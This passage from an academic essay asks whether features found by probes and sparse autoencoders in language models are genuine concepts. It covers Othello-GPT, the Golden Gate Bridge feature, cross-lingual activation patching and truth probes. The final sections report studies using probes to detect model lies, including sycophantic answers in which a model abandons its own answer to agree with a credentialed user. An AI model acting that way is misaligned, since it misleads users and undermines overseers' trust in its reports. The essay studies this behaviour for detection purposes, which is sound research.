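A probe can also fail because researchers chose the wrong categories for it to detect. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes research on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found that only nonlinear probes could detect whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes succeeded.

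Successful transfer doesn't prove that there is a shared bridge feature either. The third number in the example might respond to any large structure, or to water if the bridge texts in both contexts happen to mention it. If it responds to water, the probe would transfer perfectly from A to B but fail in a context where the bridges cross railway lines. Near-miss negatives would catch some of these cases, but only if the researcher has thought of the right ones. Yetman mentions probes that seemed to detect truth until researchers tested them on negated statements.

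Yetman replies that a probe that follows a correlate can still tell us something. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain treats their activity as information about objects. This is a fair defence of probes as a source of information, but it helps less with recognition across contexts, because something that correlates with bridges in one context may not do so in another.

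### Whether the model uses the feature

Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something, without claiming that all four are necessary. Applied to a bridge feature, they are:

- **Information.** The feature carries information about bridges.
- **Exploitability.** The model can use this information.
- **Behaviour.** Using it enables the model to deal with bridges in a robust way, which means that small changes in circumstances don't upset its behaviour.
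- **Role.** The feature plays a causal role in the mechanisms that produce this behaviour.

Information here means mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. This condition is easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but Yetman denies that it represents the ink, because nobody who navigates by the map uses that information.

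A successful probe bears on the first two conditions. Yetman argues that if a small linear probe can extract the information, a large network can too, but the trained model may not actually use it. To test the other two conditions, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes in a way that fits the feature's supposed content.

Nanda and colleagues, for example, altered Othello-GPT's activations so that the probe read one square as "yours" instead of "mine". The model's predictions for the next move changed to fit the altered board. This change is much more informative than a general drop in performance, because the researchers could work out from the rules which moves should change.

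*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) sets a similar standard for a different kind of representation, structural correspondences, in which relations inside a model mirror relations outside it. For instance, language models tend to have similar activations for the names of similar colours. Because such correspondences are easy to find, Williams asks whether the model exploits them.

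Exploitation has two parts, causal sensitivity and success relevance, and Williams illustrates each with a hypothetical case that lacks it. In the first, the shades of a person's neurons happen to match some pattern in their surroundings. The match represents nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. In the second, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances between the patterns, but the frog's success in catching flies doesn't depend on how well those distances match the asteroids.

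Williams's best evidence of causal sensitivity is a study by Merullo and colleagues. They found that when a model gives the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a vector that changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to name China made it answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

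Success relevance is harder to show because the model might be tracking how people write about something instead of the thing itself. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news doesn't spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has predicted human text correctly but answered the question wrongly. Williams argues that whether the model's task is to predict text or to answer the question depends on what training rewarded, as in the functional account of errors.

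Yetman thinks success is too much to require of a representation. Someone who always lines up a map's compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still holding a map. That seems right about representation, but recognition does require success, because nobody can recognise a bridge that isn't there. A test of recognition should therefore use Williams's standard and check whether the feature helps the model get things right.

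This makes some steering experiments less impressive. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, researchers amplified a feature for the bridge and Claude described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature can cause a false answer. Beckmann and Queloz, who cite both sets of criteria, take this as evidence that Claude exploits the feature. A test of success relevance would instead suppress the feature while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge, and check that its answers get worse. If the feature was inactive on an unusual description of the bridge, researchers could also activate it there and check that the answers improve.

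Ma and colleagues give another reason not to rely on amplification alone. Amplifying a feature that only detects "wait" may make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then recheck its work, as it usually does after that word. The output would look more thoughtful even though the feature had nothing to do with thought. When they amplified three of their candidates, accuracy never rose. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, amplifying one feature reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is a large effect, though the paper describes the results as "minimal changes or degradations". It shows that the feature can influence the model's answers, but not that reasoning is the feature's normal function.

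An intervention that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since another feature may produce the same effect. Yetman suggests rerunning the model on the same input and testing each possible cause in turn. But if removing either of two features alone has no effect, each may be sufficient on its own, or neither may matter. To distinguish these cases, the researcher also needs to run the model with both features removed.

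### Side effects of an intervention

An intervention might change what a model writes about bridges only because it changes everything the model writes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how often steering one property also changes others. They used grammatical rules to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could control how often two properties occurred together. For example, they could include extra sentences that were both positive and about science, and see whether a method confused positive sentiment with science.

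They applied linear probes and several types of SAE to two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes tracked the properties better than the SAEs did, and their results were steady until the correlation between two properties in the training data passed 0.5. Most SAE features were informative about only one property, though capturing a property fully generally took about ten features. On this evidence, the methods had separated the properties well.

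The researchers then took the SAE feature that correlated best with each value, such as past tense, and set it to five times its usual maximum. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds (a rescaled probability) of every value of every property. For each feature, they calculated

selectivity = change in the intended value / total change in the values of the other properties.

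This score is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. If steering towards the past tense changes its log-odds by 2 and changes the values of voice, sentiment and subject area by a total of 5, the score is 0.4. Average scores for different SAEs and models ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. The total covers seven to nine values, so at a score of 0.25 each changed on average by about half as much as the intended one. The best individual features scored higher, some above 1.

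When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two features can therefore act independently inside a model even when each one changes several properties of its output.

The sentences were artificial, the steering was strong, and the researchers measured its effects with probes rather than in the text the models wrote. The features that best detect a property may also not be the ones that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues had found earlier. Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated influence on the output. Their study shows that a feature can detect a property well and still have such side effects, though it doesn't show that every feature has them.

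Someone who suppresses a bridge feature should therefore also ask the model about tunnels, ferries and San Francisco. If those answers get worse too, the feature may have a more general function. Yetman describes a similar check, which Jacqueline Harding calls the control condition. The researcher changes what an activation indicates about one property, then checks that probes for another property still give roughly the same results.

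### Applying information under another manifestation

A feature could pass all these tests and still not help the model connect what it learns about a thing on different occasions. For Millikan, making that connection is the point of reidentifying the thing. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues tested whether features help in this way, but a researcher could test it with an invented fact, which the model can't have learned in training.

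The prompt might contain the statement that the orange crossing north of San Francisco will be closed on Tuesday, followed by a question about whether anyone can drive over the Golden Gate Bridge that day. A second question would be about the Bay Bridge, which is in the same city but doesn't fit the description, so it should still be open. If the model answers both correctly, it has connected the description with the name, but it may have done so without using the feature that the probe found.

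To find out, the researcher could suppress the feature while the model reads the description and ask again. The test should also include a version in which the name "Golden Gate Bridge" appears in both the announcement and the question, so that the model can answer by matching words. If suppression makes the model answer wrongly only when the announcement uses the description, the feature helps the model carry information from the description to the name. If the model answers wrongly in both versions, the intervention may simply have damaged its ability to read the announcement.

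A more demanding version would replace the Golden Gate feature with a Bay Bridge feature while the model reads the description. If the model uses these features to track which bridge the announcement is about, it should answer that the Bay Bridge is closed and the Golden Gate Bridge is open.

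## Features for things and word meanings across languages, wordings and images

Much of the case for calling features concepts comes from one study of one model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest SAE had room for about 34 million features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for the general public, Anthropic said it had found "millions of concepts".

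### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

To check how specific the feature was, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. Weak activations occurred on text about similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. Because the sample contained only texts on which the feature was active, it could reveal false alarms but not mentions of the bridge that left the feature inactive.

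Templeton and colleagues say that misses are hard to measure because producing texts about something without bias is difficult. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every sentence they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is impressive because, even excluding the roughly 65% of the SAE's features that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, nearly 12 million features remain.

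The Russian and Vietnamese names translate the words "golden gate" instead of imitating their sound, so the feature can't just be detecting the English name. But each of these sentences contains some name for the bridge. Descriptions without a name are a harder test, and the evidence from them is a handful of examples, such as "the colored bridge in SF", which Beckmann and Queloz cite.

The feature's response to pictures of the bridge is better evidence. The SAE's training data contained only text, so pictures were a held-out context, though not on purpose. Templeton and colleagues give examples of this response but no success rate.

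*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name because the text is usually unrelated to the bridge when the feature is active. This is compatible with the ratings. For example, if the feature is strongly active on 100 tokens about the bridge and weakly active on 900 about other things, counting any activation as "bridge" makes 90% of the detections false alarms, while counting only strong activation produces no false alarms. Templeton and colleagues argue that very weak activations mean little and that the largest ones have the most influence on the model. This defence is reasonable, but a test of recognition would still need a threshold fixed in advance and applied to both Greek sentences and photographs.

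### Features for errors and for addition

Two less famous features from the same study come closer to passing. The first is active on errors in computer code. It responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages. The researchers also tested a near miss, the same misspelling in directions that said to "turn rihgt", and the feature did not respond. It did respond to division by zero, a code error that involves no misspelling.

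They then changed the feature's strength. At three times its normal maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real error and printed the result that the correct code would have given. The second intervention made the model's answer worse, as one would expect if the model relied on the feature to detect errors. But it did more than remove the feature, because an SAE feature is never negative in normal operation.

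The other feature is active on functions that add. It responded to the name of a function called "bar" when "bar" was defined as x + y, but not when it was defined as x × y. It also responded when "bar" only called another function, "foo", that added. Here the model had learned something about "foo" and applied it to "bar", which is close to the last and hardest requirement of a recognition test. The feature was also among the ten most influential features when the model worked out the result of code with an addition function, which is evidence that it matters at its ordinary strength. When the feature was set to five times its maximum, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

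Templeton and colleagues chose main examples that were easy to interpret, and they suspect the model has many features for different kinds of errors. The examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are.

### Eyes in words, drawings and code

Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that they found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages. It is also active on the eyes of faces drawn with keyboard characters, and on eyes in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. An eye in SVG may be just an instruction to draw a small black circle at certain coordinates. The researchers removed all comments from the code, so no label mentioned eyes or a face.

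The word "eye", an @ sign and an instruction to draw a circle have no surface cue in common. An @ sign alone did not activate the feature, but an @ sign after a few characters that outlined the top of a head did. A small circle activated it only if the code had already drawn a larger circle for the face. The response disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing without changing the characters.

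The model reads the code from beginning to end, and nothing in the first line indicates that the circle will be part of a face. A person hearing the code read aloud wouldn't know at that point either, so that dependence on order doesn't necessarily mean the model fails to recognise an eye.

Some of the responses look like mistakes. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths was most active on the curves of the mouth. When the researchers moved these curves away from the eyes, the feature was most active on the dog's red collar. The collar is a rounded red rectangle, so this response resembles seeing a face in a cloud. Mouths are a plausible target for the feature, but it can respond to other things, just as a concept can be applied to the wrong thing.

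The study is informal. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and Tarng and colleagues give no success rates. They also steered mostly with features other than the eye feature. To turn a smile into a frown, they suppressed a feature that is active just before the model produces the word "smile". They observed that such "motor" features worked better for steering than "perceptual" features, which respond to smiles in the input. So the study provides evidence that the eye feature unites many manifestations, but not that the model uses it.

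The drawings and SVG code are both text, so for photographs researchers study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced how features in such a model influence one another and used steering to check the results. In one example, a general detector for planets fed into more specific features and finally into one that covered both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance.

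*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes a limit to this sharing. It compared the components a model uses for a task about an image with those it uses for the same task about text. Swapping the components that handle the question or generate the answer preserved performance, but swapping those that process the image or text itself reduced it. Activations for images came to resemble those for text only in later layers, and copying these into earlier layers improved the model's answers about images. A feature shared by words and pictures may therefore exist in a model but form too late for some of the processing that could use it.

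### Separating a word's meaning from its language

A feature can respond to a word in many languages because the model represents the word's meaning separately from the language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In one run, Llama 2 7B translated "book" from German into Italian, and in the other it translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts.

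The result depended on the layer. Copies from layers 0 to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Copies from about layers 12 to 16 changed it to "lemon" in Italian, and copies from later layers changed it to "book" in Italian. The language of the answer changed at an earlier layer than its meaning, so the two enter the computation at different points. The order may depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the opposite when models recalled facts.

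This still allows two explanations. The model might represent "book" as a meaning plus a language,

z = z_meaning + z_language,

or it might have a separate representation of "book" for each language and a separate route for translating between each pair. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took activations at the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts, averaged them, and put the average in place of the French word for "lemon". If the first explanation is right, the average keeps z_meaning and blurs only the language. If the second is right, it should be a confusing mixture. The model answered "book" in Chinese, and gave this answer a higher probability than when the researchers used a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement.

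One of the five languages in the average was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so part of the improvement may come from the Chinese word itself. But the model also gave the right Chinese word with high probability when the researchers copied the activation from a single German prompt, where this problem doesn't arise.

The average also can't show that the languages share a direction. Suppose again that bridges have the activation (2, 0) in English and (0, 2) in French, so the average is (1, 1). A later component that adds the two numbers gets 2 from all three, so the average would work as well as either language. A component that reads only one of the numbers would get 2 from its own language but 1 from the average. The experiment therefore counts against separate routes for each language, and shows that the patterns for different languages have the same effect in later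 layers, whether or not they point the same way.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted the averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition. When the definition was to be in English, none of the averaged prompts contained the English word. The model's definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it gave when asked directly, and sometimes closer. This is good evidence of recognition, because activations from one task in one set of languages let the model use the same meaning for a different task in another language. The results were similar in several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

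Dumas and colleagues copied whole activations, however, so their experiments don't identify a feature that carries the meaning. They also used simple words, mostly for things one can draw. They point out that they did not test words with no single equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the features behind the preeclampsia answer, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features indicated the language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The shared parts here are features rather than whole activations, and the change in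 the answer fits what those features were thought to represent.

### Descriptions and implied meanings

The evidence for different wordings is more mixed. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. Each prompt began with other descriptions paired with their words. The model produced exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one such example and 89.5% of the time with 24.

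To test whether the model was looking up answers or working them out, the researchers added an example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other things, the model gave the right word instead of the label more often. The examples about other things had helped it work out what the description meant.

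Xu and colleagues then measured how similar the model's activations were for every pair of things, and compared the tables of similarities for different sets of examples. The table for a single example correlated at 0.800 with the table for 120 examples, and the table for 24 examples correlated with it at 0.970. They conclude that the model has a conceptual structure independent of context. The similarities also correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of how alike two words are, compared with 0.464 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

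Two contexts can share this structure without sharing a direction. If a change of context rotated every activation by 90 degrees, all the similarities would stay the same, but a probe for the moon from the first context would be useless in the second. Under Grindrod's holism, the rotated pattern would have the same meaning because its relations to all the others are unchanged, but someone looking for one feature that the model reuses would not count it as the same. The comparison also covered a narrow range of contexts, varying only which examples came first and how many there were.

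Ambition is harder to recognise than the moon, because a text can imply it without naming it. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven small and medium-sized models. They had GPT-4o write pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, that both followed the structure of a sentence from an old book, so that the structure would not reveal which text had the concept. In one pair, the text with ambition has Jake confidently announcing, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and the text without it has Sarah needing "the followers to see this". The ambition set had 11,854 texts.

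The ambition probe was right 91% of the time at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, but a probe on layer 0 reached 87% when the researchers averaged over all the tokens of a text. Layer 0 comes before the model adds any context, so this probe could use only the words in the text, not how they fitted together. Words like "aim" and "million" could therefore account for most of the success on these short texts. Control tasks with random labels brought accuracy down to about 50%, but they don't rule out this explanation, because the words carry information about the true labels.

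A second experiment used stories of 32 sentences, only two of which contained the concept. Averaged over 50 stories, the output of the ambition probe rose above its usual threshold of 0.5 during those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. Keeping the old threshold for a new format satisfies a requirement that many studies do not meet. The pattern disappeared when the researchers averaged all the activations up to each word, and they infer that the model does more than register which words have occurred. But averaging over a long story would hide the effect of two sentences anyway. A detector that counted words about ambition in the current sentence might have produced the same rise and fall.

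Abdelwahab and colleagues trained each probe on a mixture of eleven settings, such as sports, politics and music, and tested it on the same mixture. They did not leave each setting out of training in turn and test on it, although their data allowed this. They did not intervene on the models either.

### What steers best and what stays the same

Other researchers have concentrated on intervention. Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues looked for 512 concepts in large language and vision-language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which was published in *Science* in February 2026. The concepts fell into five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, places someone might prefer, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. The search for "conspiracy theorist", for example, began with 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated prompts, according to MIT News' *Exposing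 biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

The method fits a predictor f to the activations x₁, …, xₙ of these prompts and asks in which directions f changes most. For each activation it computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which f rises fastest, and then the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The concept vectors come from the top eigenvectors of M, the directions along which f is most sensitive overall. If f depends only on the first of two numbers, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 0), and so is the top eigenvector. Unlike a difference of means, this method could reveal that one label covers two patterns. For example, if f rises only with the first number for English texts and only with the second for French texts, an even mixture of the two gives M two equally large eigenvalues instead of a single large one.

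When steered with the "conspiracy theorist" vector, a model explained a famous photograph of the Earth, taken from Apollo 17, as a conspiracy theorist would. Beaglehole and colleagues also report that their vectors transfer across human languages.

A model can talk like a conspiracy theorist without recognising one, just as a flatterer may have no concept of flattery. Moods, fears and personas are mostly ways for the model to behave. To show that the model also uses the vectors for recognition, we could steer it against the "conspiracy theorist" vector and check that it gets worse at recognising conspiracy theorists in other people's writing, but not at recognising, say, ordinary sceptics.

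There is direct evidence that the best vector for producing a behaviour can be a poor candidate for a concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, in two Llama models and two Qwen models. They presented each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. A typical prompt listed a few example pairs and then a new word for the model to pair in the same way.

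The attention part of each layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the activation. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads in two ways. To measure a head's causal effect, they scrambled the examples so that the relation was lost, restored the output that this head normally has, and calculated

effect = P(right answer, head restored) − P(right answer, head not restored).

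To measure stability, they checked whether a head's outputs were more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different ones, whatever the format. They then added up the outputs of the top-ranked causal heads to get a function vector, a tool from earlier work, and those of the top-ranked stable heads to get what they call a concept vector.

The two rankings shared only 0 to 4 of their top 20 heads, depending on the model, and only 6 of their top 100 in Llama 3.1 70B. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, though they still carried some information about the format.

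The difference was plain in steering. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of English opposites with translations into French, ending with the word "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding a vector for opposites changed the probabilities as follows:

| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
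|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su", presumably for "sucré", 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vectors encoded both the relation and the prompt format. Part of this may be unavoidable, because the correct answer to a multiple-choice prompt is a letter and the correct answer to an open question is a word. A pattern that acts directly on the output has to differ between the two.

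The concept vectors hardly worked when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that the model has already picked up but not to introduce one. Across the experiments, their effects were also generally smaller than those of function vectors in a matching format.

This weakens the common argument that a feature is a concept, used by the model to recognise a thing, if it responds in many contexts and steering with it works. In these models, different heads did best on each of these two tests, so evidence from one can't support a claim about the other. The vector with the strongest steering effect may be specific to a single format. To count as a concept, the same feature has to pass both tests in the same contexts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a version of each, but the steering took place in English conversations unrelated to the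 bridge. Nobody in that study suppressed the feature while the model processed Greek text or a photograph.

The models may still have concepts of these relations. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the stable heads might detect a relation and the causal heads carry it out. In that case the stable heads would be the better candidates for a concept, and the model would be using them indirectly. Alternatively, the stable heads might be a backup that has little to do with how the model normally answers. Their small effect in the ranking doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers restored one head at a time, and a relation that several heads detect together might need all of them. It would help to suppress the stable heads as a group and check whether the causal heads then lose information about the relation in every format.

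## Whether probes find one representation of truth

True sentences can differ in topic, wording and format, as "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" do. A feature that responded to both because they are true would therefore be a strong candidate for a concept. It might also help detect when a model writes something that it represents as false. For these reasons, researchers have tested truth probes across contexts more rigorously than probes for any other property.

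In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that could tell true statements from false ones on new topics, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single "truth direction" was enough to separate them. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers failed on negated statements. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed fixing this with two directions, one that tracks truth in any statement and one whose response to truth reverses when the statement contains "not".

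### Negated statements

Two numbers are enough to show how the repair works. Suppose the first number tracks truth in general and the second tracks it with a sign that flips under negation:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated statements | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements has w = (2, 4). It gives negated truths a score of 2×1 + 4×(−2) = −6 and negated falsehoods a score of 6, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second number in w averages to zero, w becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly.

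*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this reversal in the early layers of a small Llama model. Between layers 4 and 10 of 32, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. By the middle layers, such probes transferred well. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. In the example, the second number would then shrink from 2 to perhaps 0.5, and a probe trained on affirmative statements would rank negated ones correctly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

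Whether truth probes generalize also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They infer that only more capable models represent truth consistently. But they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues find that the flipping direction is still strong, so probes at a later layer might have done better.

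### Combined statements and questions

Bao and colleagues first tested whether their probes were creating the truth direction themselves. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so these probes depend on something in the trained weights.

They then trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All the AUROCs were above 0.5, but on three of the topics they were clearly lower for "or". This may be because the probes respond partly to whether either statement is false. That would help with "and", where one false statement makes the whole false, but hurt with "or", where it doesn't.

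The same probes also transferred to a new format, questions with answers, including exam questions from 57 subjects. Putting wrong answers among the worked examples at the start of the prompt made almost no difference. More surprisingly, probes trained on the exam questions themselves generally did worse than those trained on simple statements.

One of their experiments also keeps the threshold fixed. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, and the probe accepted any answer to which it gave a probability above 0.5 of being true. It accepted 80% of the answers. Accuracy was 55% across all answers and 64% among the accepted ones. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. Its scores therefore carried some information about which answers were right, but the threshold was much too low for this use.

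Probes transfer less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues built two series of increasingly hard tasks, one from facts about cities and one from arithmetic. A probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can take a shortcut on the two-city task by checking each city without keeping a count. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on sums with three.

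Some of these failures may not concern truth. If the model hasn't computed (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), it has no representation of whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true for a probe to find. The failures on city lists are better evidence, since a probe trained on those lists could recover a fair amount of accuracy. But the statements also get longer as the tasks get harder, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length.

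They also found that instructions matter. In one condition the model just read the statement, and in the other the prompt asked, "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes from the two conditions were almost perpendicular. Yet the question improved some transfer. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. A person can also read a sentence without deciding whether it is true, so a test of recognition should probably ask the model whether the statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle: Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance* (2025), Haller and his colleagues changed the statements instead of the instructions.

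### The angles between truth probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, are the most pessimistic about transfer. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each to predict whether the model's answer was right. Probes transferred among three datasets of general knowledge questions, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on the datasets they were trained on.

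The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, although it was above 0.7 for two of the general knowledge sets. When Azizian and colleagues trained the probes to use as few numbers from the activation as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their numbers. They also trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, which is the right way to hold out a context. Performance fell substantially in every domain. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes did worse than a probe trained on the target dataset.

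"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these angles. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 would be far more closely aligned than chance predicts.

These probes also differed from the earlier ones in that they predicted the model's own errors. A model that gives a wrong answer often has no better answer available, so these probes may be detecting uncertainty. A model could represent truth in one way and still represent uncertainty about a date quite differently from uncertainty about a calculation.

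The angle itself can mislead, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and two probes can disagree about the second group without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

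For example, w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the first number has a variance of 99, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so if one probe was made for that data and sorts it almost perfectly, another whose scores agree with it will sort it well too. The result shows that a wide angle between two probes is poor evidence for separate representations, but agreement between their scores can't establish that the representation is shared.

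### The spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues propose that a model has some truth directions that work in almost every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics. Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 in the domains they were trained on and transferred well between the five types.

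Probes trained on the five types of truth failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model exam questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had suggested an answer. The second answer counted as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user, and as honest if the user had suggested the model's own answer. The other set began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and true statements counted as the lies because they went against what the user expected.

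A probe trained on the second set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. The labels in that set are reversed, so a probe that learned only literal truth would score 0 on ordinary statements, and one that learned something unrelated would score 0.5. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.72. It therefore seems to have partly learned literal truth, along with something specific to the pretence.

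Persuasion may also explain the sycophancy result. If the model changed its answer because a physics professor's disagreement persuaded it, there was no lie for a truth probe to detect. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct. Results were similar when the set was restricted to confident answers or to correct ones, which makes persuasion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

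When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them. They take this as evidence of a general truth direction that the narrower training sets had not revealed. But they held out no domain, so the pooled probe may just be adding separate features together. In this mixture, the same direction also has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them after the instruction to pretend, so it can't be measuring literal truth alone.

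Training after next-token prediction seems to separate sycophancy from other truth types. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. The drop in alignment also appeared in two Qwen models, but only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

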